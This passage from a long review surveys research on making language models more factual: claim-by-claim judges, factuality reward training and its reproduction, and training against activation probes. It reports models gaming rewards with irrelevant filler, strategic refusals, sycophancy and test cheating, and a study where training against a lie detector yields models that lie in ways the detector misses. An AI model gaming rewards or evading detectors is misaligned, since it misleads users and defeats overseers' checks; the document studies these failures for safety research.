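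The mildest setting of contrastive decoding scored 66%, higher than the 59% that the main comparison gives for the unguided model. If both figures come from the same questions and judge, weak contrastive decoding beat every adapter. Sun doesn't discuss this, though it may deserve more attention.

### Reasoning first

Prompts that made the model reason did much better. The table compares the change in score from asking for step-by-step reasoning with the change from TRACE-LD.

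| Generator and method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | +12.0 | +19.4 | +5.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, TRACE-LD | −2.0 | −5.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | −0.6 | +29.5 | +16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TRACE-LD | +3.9 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

The model scored 75% on TruthfulQA with a version of the prompt that asked for brief thought and a short reply. Its answers were less than half as long as the unguided model's, so longer answers don't explain the gain.

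The reasoning prompt's 12-point gain for Llama on TruthfulQA comes from only 200 questions and may shrink on the full set of 817. Asking the model to criticise and revise its answer gained 12.5 points on the same 200 questions but only 3.1 on all 817. That was the only significant improvement on the full set (p = 0.021), and it would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for the three methods Sun tested there. The reasoning prompt's gains on HaluEval and TriviaQA are better evidence because each test used 500 questions.

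Sun's conclusions don't extend to weak base models, where the earlier gains may well have been real. The tests also used Sun's own reimplementations of DoLa and inference-time intervention, because DoLa's official code doesn't support Llama 3.

### Checking an answer one claim at a time

Short questions with one right answer are easy to mark. A biography may contain thirty facts, of which ten are wrong, so a judge for long answers needs to mark its parts. Most recent work uses a procedure introduced by a metric called FActScore:

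1. A language model splits the answer into short claims, each stating one fact.
2. A search retrieves passages about each claim, from Wikipedia or the web.
3. A language model decides whether the passages support the claim.

Factual precision is the share of claims that the passages support. If an answer makes 20 claims and the judge finds support for 15, its precision is 75%. An unsupported claim may be false, or the search may have missed the evidence. The judge is appealing because it costs less than professional fact-checkers, who took about nine minutes and charged around $4 per biography.

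A model rewarded for precision can raise its score by stating only the few facts it is sure of. One alternative, F1@*K*, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target *K*, up to a maximum of 1. It discourages short answers but can favor longer ones that are no more accurate. With *K* at 100 and precision fixed at 78%, F1@*K* rises from about 0.63 for an answer with 67 claims to about 0.88 for one with 135.

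### The original case for factuality rewards

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made the simplest case for training on such scores in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They sampled several biographies of each person and several answers to each medical question from a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. They rated these with FActScore and used every pair with different scores as a training pair for DPO. When tested on people and conditions absent from the training data, the resulting model had an error rate 58% lower than Llama-2's standard chat version on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions.

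Tian and colleagues had used FActScore both to provide the training signal and to measure the results, so they also hired people to check answers from the earlier Llama-1 model. The table gives the share of facts rated correct before and after DPO.

| Task | FActScore | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 66.9% → 92.1% | 58.2% → 84.6% |
| Medical questions | 53.4% → 80.6% | 66.2% → 83.8% |

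The gain measured by human raters was as large as the gain measured by the judge on biographies, and about two-thirds as large on medical questions. This is some of the best evidence that optimising a learned factuality score can improve accuracy as well as the score. But the raters used the same Wikipedia articles as the judge, so they could not have caught errors in Wikipedia, and the test covers only two narrow kinds of question. The gains were also much smaller for Llama-2's chat version, whose precision rose from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medical questions.

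A second version of the method used no reference text. It turned each claim into a question, asked a Llama model that question 20 times, and used the share of the most common answer as the claim's score. This also reduced errors, but usually by less. This version can't detect a misconception that the model repeats every time, because it gives that claim the highest possible score.

Lin, Gao and colleagues extended the approach to general instructions in *FLAME* (2024). Their pilot study found that better training answers could make a model worse. A seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model scored 39.1 on biographies, and 55.4 when it could search for information. They used DPO to make the model prefer the answers it wrote with search to those it wrote without, and its score without search fell to 23.5. When they instead ranked the model's own answers by FActScore, the score was 41.6. They concluded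 that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to state things it doesn't know.

FLAME therefore trains on the generator's own answers wherever an instruction calls for facts, and combines a factuality judge with one for following instructions. A 70-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 47.9 on biographies, 5.6 points more than the same model with standard training. Its answers won 51.2% of comparisons with the standard model's, so the extra accuracy did not seem to make it less helpful. The two models did not differ significantly on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. The original model, given five example biographies and no fine-tuning, scored 53.1 on biographies, so FLAME avoided some of the accuracy loss from standard training but did not improve on the model it started from.

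### A reward that pays for volume

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published gain. The researchers had reason to look beyond ordinary reasoning training, because on six benchmarks of long answers, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had precision 10 and 13 points lower than comparable models without that training. Reasoning prompts may help with Sun's short questions, but reasoning does not reduce false statements in every setting.

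Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to reason about facts before answering. For an answer with *T* claims, of which the judge finds *S* supported, the reward is

*S*/(1 + *T*) + λ ln(1 + *S*) + μ*w*

where *w* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Answers in the wrong format get −1. The first term is nearly the factual precision, the second pays for detail and the third is meant to keep answers relevant. Their main model used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1.

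Even with λ at zero, the reward favours longer answers. At 80% precision, an answer with five claims scores 4/6, or 0.67, and one with 20 claims scores 16/21, or 0.76. That difference is almost as large as the whole relevance bonus. Padding an inaccurate answer raises the reward even more. If five of an answer's ten claims are supported, its first term is 5/11, or 0.45. Adding ten true but irrelevant statements raises that term to 15/21, or 0.71, while irrelevance can lower the reward by at most 0.1.

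This happened in early experiments, where the model answered a question about Leon Wildes by saying that he was an immigration lawyer and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only precision, average precision rose by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Rewarding detail as well raised both precision and detail further, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers even less often.

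| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

With the relevance bonus, the model's precision rose by 23.1 points and it made 23% more supported claims, with no loss of helpfulness as rated by GPT-4o. Different language models checked the answers during training and in the final test, but both sets followed the same procedure and searched the web with Google, so they probably share some errors. Nobody checked the answers by hand, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge and attribute to the cost.

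### Gains from saying more, and from saying nothing

Huang and Chen (2024) reported in *FactAlign* that F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5 for a two-billion-parameter model. Their method marks whole answers as good or bad according to their F1, and marks a sentence as good only if the judge supports every claim in it. They drew new answers from the current generator for three rounds. Stopping after one round gave an F1 of 77.1, which fits the earlier evidence that training examples go out of date as the generator changes.

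Most of the gain came from the model making more claims, as Huang and Chen acknowledge. The average number of claims doubled from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. The model became more informative, but its error rate stayed about the same, so its average answer also contained about twice as many unsupported claims.

The gain in *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) came from refusals. Its reward gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, plus a term for correct facts in the model's reasoning. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns 3*p* − 1 on average, so declining earns more whenever *p* is below two-thirds.

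On SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard factual questions, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while its refusals rose by the same amount, from 20.3% to 40.7%. Its share of correct answers stayed at 1.7%, or five of the 300 questions. Making fewer false statements helps people who would have believed them, but a headline that mentions only reduced hallucination leaves out that the model had not learned any facts.

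The fact-checking reward contributed little to this. When Ren and colleagues combined it with the format reward alone, without the reward for correct answers and refusals, wrong answers rose from 74.0% to 80.7%. Adding the fact-checking reward to the other two reduced wrong answers by three points on SimpleQA but increased them by 17 points on the Chinese version.

*FAITH* (2026) samples several answers to each question, uses their consistency to estimate whether the generator has learned the answer, and writes that estimate into the prompt. Training then rewards the generator for responding in line with the estimate. The published version, which also corrects answers with retrieved documents in a final step, gained about ten points on average across four question sets.

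### Rebuilding five methods

In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues published *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the first independent reproduction of FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and Chen and colleagues' method (called FactGRPO in the paper). They first repeated each experiment as closely as they could in its original setting, but none of the five reproduced completely.

| Method and measure | Published change | Change in the reproduction |
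|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography score against standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FactAlign, F1@100 of the released eight-billion-parameter model | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| KnowRL, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FAITH without the retrieval step, average precision | +1.2 | +0.3 |

The failures have different causes, so the rows are best read separately. FLAME did improve factuality, but by less than the original paper reported. Its claim about helpfulness did not hold up, as its answers won 37.7% of comparisons with the standard model's, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. Amatya and colleagues had to replace FLAME's unreleased judges and a discontinued version of GPT-4, and they can't say how much these substitutions contributed to the differences.

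FactAlign did better than the summary suggests. The released model made almost as many claims as the generator it was built from, but unsupported claims fell by 19% and supported ones rose by 6%. Precision rose from 67.5% to 73.0%. Amatya and colleagues found a similar gain when they used Wikipedia instead of web search as evidence. These figures come from the same judging procedure and don't amount to a human check, but they do show the intended kind of change. A separate attempt to retrain the method from scratch lost 2.6 points, but it left out the general-purpose training data, and Huang and Chen had already reported that the method doesn't work without it.

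KnowRL's score reproduced almost exactly, but the test showed that the score meant little. Of 500 SimpleQA questions, the original generator attempted 449 and answered nine correctly, while the released KnowRL model attempted 35 and answered two correctly. Accuracy on attempted questions nearly tripled even though the KnowRL model gave fewer correct answers.

The method was also fragile when retrained. With the learning rate in the released code, the generator refused nearly every question. It did the same with the paper's learning rate when Amatya and colleagues skipped an initial stage of supervised training. With that stage and the paper's settings, it refused only 0.2% of the time. The incentive to refuse was the same in all these runs, so whether the generator exploited it depended on training details.

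Amatya and colleagues used about a tenth of the original training in their reproduction of FactGRPO. Before evaluating the model, they predicted that it would fall far short of the published gain. It did, but this is weak evidence about what the full training would have achieved.

### One generator for all five

Amatya and colleagues then trained all five methods on the same generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o marked answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The researchers scored long answers with VeriScore, which extracts claims and checks each one against ten web search results. A language model judged whether each claim was relevant to the request. The last two columns of the table give the average share of a biography's claims that were supported, and the average share that were both supported and relevant. All figures except the number of claims are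 percentages.

| Generator | SimpleQA: right / wrong / declined | TruthfulQA: right | Claims per biography | Supported | Supported and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 3.4 / 15.4 / 81.2 | 41.6 | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 11.7 / 85.1 | 42.4 | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 / 15.5 / 81.3 | 43.5 | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 14.6 / 82.2 | 40.3 | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 |
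| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 53.4 / 41.4 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 95.1 / 0.0 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 |

No method did substantially better than the original generator, which had no extra training. On TruthfulQA, FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL scored within two points of the original generator, while FactGRPO and FAITH scored about 18 and 25 points lower. On a second set of long answers, to general factual requests, the four methods whose models wrote at length scored close to the original generator.

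Accuracy alone is a poor summary of the results in the SimpleQA column. FactGRPO gave 18 more correct answers per 1,000 questions, but also 380 more wrong ones. FLAME gave two fewer correct answers and 37 fewer wrong ones, which many users would prefer. The study doesn't test whether that drop in errors is significant.

FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because its answers were so short. They averaged three words, against 274 for the unmodified generator, and usually contained one claim or none. On general requests, FAITH's precision was 10% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78% when they were left out. The short answers came from the supervised stage, where the training examples were one-word or very short answers to quiz questions, rather than from optimising a judge's score.

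Besides FAITH, only FactGRPO produced a significant gain. With irrelevant claims removed, its F1 on biographies was 0.342, compared with 0.325. Raising the target number of claims, *K*, from 20 to 23 made the difference insignificant.

### Did the generators hack their rewards?

Amatya and colleagues argue that the rewards favour length, format or brevity over facts, and that the models exploit this. They give examples of filler, meaning claims that are true but irrelevant. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model replied that it didn't know him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term of the reward. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model described the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa instead and scored 0.67. Both examples come from a run that left out the relevance bonus, but adding the bonus changed the results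 very little.

These cases clearly show that the reward gives credit for filler, but not that training produced the filler. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, at the low end of the range for methods that wrote long answers. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the number of supported claims per biography by 1.1 for FactGRPO and by 1.4 for the generator without extra training. FactGRPO's reward also hardly rose over the 400 training steps, so the model had little chance to learn to exploit it.

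The same doubt applies to the other methods. If the generators had learned to hack their rewards, their answers should have scored higher on those rewards than the original generator's answers. When Amatya and colleagues scored each generator's answers with its own reward, the scores mostly hadn't risen. KnowRL's answers scored no higher, and FLAME's scored slightly lower.

The large losses arose during supervised training, before optimisation against the rewards began. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA was already 23.6% after supervised training, and reinforcement learning then changed it by half a point. FAITH's was 16.5% at the same stage. The final stage changed short-answer accuracy by at most 0.7 points for any method with a separate supervised stage, so the common benchmark mainly tests each method's supervised training data. It gives much weaker evidence about the effects of optimising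 hard against a factuality judge.

The clearest evidence of hacking comes from Chen and colleagues' fully trained models, whose win rate fell to 36.9% as their precision and detail rose.

### Scores that move more than the models do

The way answers were scored often affected the results more than the method being tested. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untouched generator's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, presumably because much true information about a person never reaches their Wikipedia page. FLAME and FactGRPO, which had scored slightly below the untouched generator, now scored above it. FactGRPO's advantage was significant, so a paper that used Wikipedia alone could have reported a success.

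Replacing GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the judge changed up to a third of the verdicts on TruthfulQA and raised the unmodified generator's measured accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%. FactGRPO and FAITH still showed large losses, so large differences can persist when the judge changes, even when small ones don't.

The target *K* had a similar effect. Researchers often set it to the median number of claims among the models they happen to compare. For one fixed set of biographies, the unmodified generator's F1 fell from 0.442 to 0.331 when *K* rose from 5 to 29. The measurement is also noisy, since VeriScore returned identical lists less than half the time when it extracted claims from the same answers twice.

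### Three hundred claims checked by hand

Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each generator, without seeing the automatic verdicts. They judged whether the search results supported each claim and whether the claim was relevant.

The two people agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore gave the same verdict as they did on 84% of those. That is a respectable result for an automatic judge, but VeriScore rejected too many claims. People agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so its precision figures are probably too low. If those rates held for every biography, the untouched generator's true precision would be nearer 57% than the 35% VeriScore gave it. This estimate is rough because the sample mixed biographies with other answers and deliberately balanced accepted and rejected claims.

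The relevance judge had the same bias. People agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the scores overstate the amount of filler.

Errors of this kind matter more when the judge supplies a reward, because a generator trained on its verdicts learns to avoid the kinds of true statement that the search tends to miss, which are likely to be the more obscure ones. A filter that makes the same error loses only the claim it rejects. Neither the five papers nor the reproduction measured this effect on generators.

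The audit is small, and both people who did it were authors of the study. They worked from search results that the system had retrieved, so they couldn't correct for evidence it had missed.

### How much the reproduction settles

The common benchmark used a single generator with eight billion parameters, and all four datasets are in English. Amatya and colleagues trained adapters, which add a small number of new weights, whereas some of the original papers updated the whole model. They also gave most methods less training than the original papers did. They trained each method only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary with a different random seed. They contacted five research groups about discrepancies, but only one had replied when they wrote the paper.

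FLAME was also at a disadvantage on the common benchmark. The method trains a model on its own answers so that it doesn't learn to state unfamiliar facts, but here the supervised training data came from people and from Llama-2-70B, a different and larger model. The poor result may therefore reflect the problem that FLAME is meant to prevent.

The study gives good reason to doubt that a developer with a modest budget would get the published results from these methods, but it is much weaker evidence that factuality rewards can't work. The human ratings in Tian and colleagues' experiments and the reproduced improvement in FactAlign's released model both suggest that they can. No one has yet checked the largest claimed gain, Chen and colleagues' 23 points, with human raters or independently rerun the method with the full amount of training.

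### What a claim of improved truthfulness should report

Sun and Amatya and colleagues both end with recommendations. Together with the problems they found, these suggest a minimum:

- **Short questions:** the shares of all questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, before and after. Accuracy on attempted questions can't replace them.
- **Long answers:** the numbers of supported and unsupported claims, how many were relevant, and how the score treats answers that make no claims.
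- **Baselines:** the same generator without the method, with a lower temperature and with a prompt to reason first.
- **Data:** any overlap between the training data and the benchmark, and whether anyone used the benchmark to choose settings.
- **Judges:** results from judges in at least two model families, and from two sources of evidence for long answers.
- **Human check:** labels for a sample of the final outputs by people who can't see the judge's verdicts. The sample should include claims that the judge rejected.
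- **Uncertainty:** confidence intervals for the change, and more than one training run.

The last item rules out many small gains. In Sun's full test of TRACE-LD, the outcome changed on about a fifth of the 817 questions. At that rate, a method must gain about three points to be distinguishable from no change at the usual 95% level, or about nine points if the test has only 100 questions.

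## Training on detectors that read a model's internal activations

Searching the web for every claim in an answer is slow and expensive, and a judge that only reads the answer can mistake a made-up claim for a fact if it is stated confidently. A probe may avoid both problems by reading the generator's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. These may show that a claim is a guess even when the wording doesn't.

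### What a probe reads

If a model writes that a minor politician was born on 14 March 1871, the text doesn't show whether the date was remembered or invented, but the model may process the two differently. Developers can train a probe on the model's activations for claims that someone has already checked. The probe then needs very little extra compute to score new claims, because the model computes the activations anyway.

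The detector's score is closer to a measure of the model's confidence than of truth. The model may process a popular misconception the same way it processes a fact. Labels checked for accuracy help only if the activations for confident errors differ from those for real knowledge.

Training a generator on a probe's score changes the generator's activations as well as its text, so the probe's readings may stop being valid. Developers can guard against this by running the generator's text through a frozen copy of the original model and applying the probe to the copy's activations. Training doesn't change the copy, so the score depends only on the text. The generator can still exploit the probe's errors, but only by changing its text, as with any fixed text judge.

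### Rewarding a model for repairing its own claims

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, used a frozen copy in this way. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, to repair false claims in its own long answers. Their procedure has four steps:

1. One probe marks the words that make up each checkable claim.
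2. Another estimates the probability that the claim is false. The program acts if this is at least 0.7.
3. The generator sees the claim again in a separate prompt, chooses to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage that does so.
4. A probe for retractions or a probe for corrections scores the passage from the frozen model's activations, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring repairs more likely.

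Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, provided the labels for all four probes. It used web search to check about five million claims from the generator's answers, and graded about 660,000 attempted repairs. Before training, only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim. Because retracting is easier, Prasad and colleagues capped the reward at 0.65 for a retraction and 0.95 for a specific correction. The original model, prompted as a judge, also screened out vague or unreadable repairs.

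They estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Having Gemini check every repair would have cost at least $344,000.

### Where the 58% comes from

The full system reduced false claims by 58%. The table breaks this down, with counts averaged over three runs of the evaluation.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
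| Trained model, without repairs | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Repairs inserted while the model writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Successful repairs credited | 7.4 | 13 points |

Someone who used the trained model without the probes would get only the 10% reduction. The model's answers still contained about 63 claims each, so this reduction was real and did not come simply from saying less.

The 35 points come indirectly. Once the program inserts a repair right after a false claim, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer, perhaps because its own retractions lead it to write more cautiously. Much of the reduction needs no training, since the original model made 31% fewer false claims with the same probes and inserted repairs. Ordinary fine-tuning on the repair data raised the reduction to 39% in a single run, but left the model's own rate of false claims unchanged. The 58% includes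 the effect of choosing the best of 32 candidate repairs, but the published counts imply a reduction of about 57% without that step.

The last 13 points come from counting a false claim as resolved if the next passage fixes or withdraws it. The probes caught 56% of the false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. In one answer, the model invented a businessman in the tax case *Eisner v. Macomber*, then withdrew the claim by saying that the case did not seem to exist, although it is a well-known US Supreme Court decision.

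After training, the model also stopped acting as a second check on the probe. About 15% of the flagged claims were true. When asked to reconsider these, the original model kept between 29% and 44%, but the trained model kept almost none. The published reward rules score only corrections and retractions, and the probes behind them were trained on repairs to false claims, so nothing taught the model to keep a true one. The 58% figure already accounts for this, since it counts each spoiled true claim as false. But without the second check, lowering the probe's threshold would do more damage.

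The probes chose repairs better than the original model did when prompted to rate them from 1 to 10. With 256 candidates from the untrained model for each false claim, the probes' choices resolved 34% of the correctly flagged claims and the prompted model's choices resolved 22%, compared with 17% for a single draw. This supports the idea that activations hold information that the model's ratings don't reflect. However, the probes had been trained on hundreds of thousands of grades and the prompted model on none, so a text classifier trained on the same grades would be a fairer comparison.

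### The same model labelled and graded

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the labels for the probes and also counted the false claims in the final test, using the same prompts, so the test is only partly independent. However, the generator trained on the probes' scores and the test questions were new, so the result still shows that the generator did more than exploit the probes' mistakes.

As in the gold-judge experiments, the test can't detect the grader's mistakes, although Gemini at least has outside evidence from its searches. If Gemini wrongly rejects true claims, as VeriScore often did, the probes learn to reward the model for withdrawing them, and Gemini then counts each withdrawal as an improvement.

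Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels and grades by hand, but they don't report how often their judgments matched Gemini's. The evidence that the answers were as good as before also comes from Gemini, which picked the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time.

### When an undetected lie pays best

The Goodfire experiment did not reward false claims. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied a harder case, in which false claims get a higher reward as long as nobody notices them.

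The dataset has 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question about them, a truthful answer and a lie. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the lie denies it. The lies contradict facts in the prompt, so they differ from the honest errors of a model that doesn't know the answer.

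Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to label the rest. The labels imitate raters who prefer a pleasant lie but reject it if a detector alerts them. An uncaught lie scores 2 points, the truth 1 and a caught lie −1. Under the usual preference formula, the raters choose an uncaught lie over the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie over the truth 12% of the time (the paper states 5%).

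They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on these preferences, either offline or on-policy. Offline training used DPO on the fixed pairs. In on-policy training, the model wrote its own answers, a reward model trained on the same preferences scored them, and GRPO updated the model. The table shows three of the resulting models, tested on 100 prompts. Before this training, Llama lied in 22% of its answers.

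| Training | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies in the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy (GRPO) | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy (GRPO) | 57% | 93% |
| Offline (DPO) | 82% | 15% |

With on-policy training, the change from honesty to lying was abrupt. When the detector's sensitivity (the share of lies it caught) fell below about 70–75%, more than 85% of answers were lies, and nearly all of them passed the detector. With offline training, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities.

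The on-policy result is worrying because the model must have learned to favour lies that the detector misses. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies and the model can't predict which, a lie scores 2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t* points on average. The truth scores 1, so lies score lower on average once the detector catches more than a third of them. At 57% sensitivity, the average lie would score only 0.29, yet the model still lies 93% of the time. Fresh answers helped in the earlier comparisons of DPO, but here they also gave the model more chances to find the detector's errors.

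The probe catches more lies if the developer accepts more false alarms. It caught about 68% of lies when it flagged about 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when it flagged 1%. A developer who chose the first setting to save reviewers' time could end up with a dishonest model. With a more accurate reward model, the probe had to catch a larger share of lies before training produced an honest model.

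The KL penalty also reduced lying, mainly with the less sensitive detector. At about 70% sensitivity, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers as undetected lies. At about 90% sensitivity, the penalty made much less difference, and with DPO the researchers found no effect. The penalty probably helped because it held the model close to a version that seldom lied. It would do less for hallucination, where the original model already makes many false claims.

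The check on these results is good. GPT-4o was given the background facts and judged whether each answer contradicted them, agreeing with people 91% of the time. It had no part in the detector or the reward, though it was one of the models that wrote the dataset. The main weakness is that the study covers only one dataset with simulated raters, so the exact sensitivity at which lying becomes prevalent may differ in other settings.

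### Accuracy before training is a poor guide

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that testing a detector's accuracy beforehand does little to predict how well training on it will work. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on three tasks with flawed rewards and used either a probe or a text judge to try to stop it from exploiting the flaws. They repeated each condition ten times. Their probes read the activations of the model in training, not those of a frozen copy.

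In the medical task, a patient's question ends with a leading suggestion, which is wrong half the time. An answer earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician and half a point for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion. Without a detector, the model learned to agree with patients. A basic probe did not reduce this. An improved probe cut agreement with wrong suggestions by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward, but lowered medical performance by about one point. An improved text judge reduced agreement as much without that drop.

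The medical probes' accuracy did not reflect this difference, as the basic probe classified 62% of answers correctly on a test set and the improved one 61%. They were the same probe with different thresholds. The basic version caught 18% of the sycophantic answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, while the improved version caught 75% and wrongly flagged 48%. The improved version also used easier training questions and dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, and each change helped. A detector that wrongly flags nearly half of acceptable answers would be useless as a filter on a finished product, but it can still be used in training because the model can always write more answers.

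The biography task is closer to the factuality rewards that score an answer claim by claim. Its reward adds three scores, each between 0 and 1: the number of claims divided by 15, the share of those claims that a Wikipedia extract supports, and a language model's rating of the writing. The flaw doubles the weight on the number of claims.

| Training | Number of claims | Share supported | Writing |
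|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Reward without the flaw | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Flawed reward, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| With basic text judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| With improved text judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| With basic probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| With improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

Without a detector, the model went from four or five claims per biography to about 14, with only one in nine supported. The improved text judge, a more capable model with a lower threshold, cut the rate of such biographies by 86 percentage points, while the improved probe cut it by only 9. Even with the best judge, the share of supported claims stayed well below the 49% achieved by training without the flaw. The paper's overall performance score would have hidden the problem, since it was 1.46 for the model that invented most of its claims and 1.25 for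 the one trained with the improved judge.

Wong and colleagues had people check 139 claims from 25 biographies. The human judgments matched the automatic verdicts 88.5% of the time, which is adequate for detecting differences as large as these.

The probe's failure here isn't strong evidence against probes in general. This probe was trained on an existing collection of other models' hallucinations. It caught 68% of the invented biographies in a test set, but only about 30% of those the generator wrote during training. It ranked pairs of one invented and one acceptable biography correctly 68% of the time. The Goodfire probe for false claims, which was trained on its own generator's text, scored 94% on its test claims. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on earlier biography runs. It ranked 92% of pairs correctly in a small test, but they did not train a generator against it.

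### Random errors and shared errors

The coding task, where the model could cheat its way past the tests, provides the clearest explanation of why accuracy predicts so little. Wong and colleagues simulated judges by reversing a random 10% or 30% of the true verdicts. Both did as well as or better than real detectors of similar or higher accuracy. Before training, the real text judge had classified 86% of answers correctly and the probe 76%.

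The model can't learn to exploit random errors. Cheating earned 3.5 points if the judge missed it and 0.5 if the judge caught it. If the judge is right 90% of the time and errs at random, cheating earns 0.8 on average. An honest attempt, which succeeded about 35% of the time, earns about 1.25 after allowing for false alarms. But if a real judge is right 90% of the time and always misses one kind of cheating, that kind earns 3.5 every time. The lie-detector study fits this reasoning, since the models there could gain reward from lying only by finding lies that the detector missed.

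More capable text judges remained more effective when models were trained against them. Before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B each classified about 85% of the test answers correctly, but models trained against GLM later solved 19.4% of the coding problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen. Debate, by contrast, doesn't require a different judge.

A second judge may not be an independent check, because much of what fooled the judge used in training also fooled models from other developers. In three coding runs against the Qwen judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges, not used in training, lost 34%, 33% and 30% on the same answers. These estimates are rough (one interval runs from 19% to 50%), and stronger judges might have done better.

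### Turning probe scores into preference pairs

A small study of toxic language gave a milder result. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had a one-billion-parameter Gemma model write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. For each comment, they paired the replies that a judge scored as least and most toxic, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The judge was either a text classifier, a single probe, or the average of ten probes.

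Toxic replies fell from 23% to 11% when the text classifier chose the training pairs, to 14% with one probe and to 15% with ten. The test used 100 prompts and one run per method, so the classifier and the single probe differ by three replies. The same classifier also graded the replies, which favours the method that used it to choose training pairs. It had labelled the probes' training data too, so its grading of the probes has the same flaw as Gemini's grading.

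Adding the probe's score directly to the training objective helped much less. When Wehner and Fritz trained the model to imitate toxic comments, its toxicity rate rose to 38%, and a penalty based on either one probe or ten lowered it only to 35%.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What rewarded the bad behaviour | Activations the probe read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | nothing | frozen original model | fewer false claims |
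| Cundy and Gleave | the labels, for uncaught lies | original model | honesty or undetected lies |
| Wong and colleagues | a flaw in the main reward | model in training | success in the medical task, little effect on biographies |
| Wehner and Fritz, preference pairs | nothing | original model | less toxicity |
| Wehner and Fritz, direct penalty | the toxic training text | model in training | little effect |

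The studies differ most consistently in whether anything else rewarded the behaviour that the probe was meant to reduce. A probe with ordinary errors was still useful when nothing else rewarded that behaviour, but when something did, the model gained from each probe error it exploited. This pattern comes from a handful of experiments rather than a controlled comparison, and the studies also differ in model size, probe quality and amount of training.

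A probe seems safest to train on when it has learned from similar text, catches most of the bad answers and doesn't have to work against another reward. Reading activations only from the original, frozen model is evidently not enough, since the lie detector did this and on-policy training still produced undetected lies. Reading them from the model being trained doesn't always lead to failure, as the medical task shows. On-policy training isn't always harmful either, since the Goodfire model also learned from its own answers.

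### The detector after training

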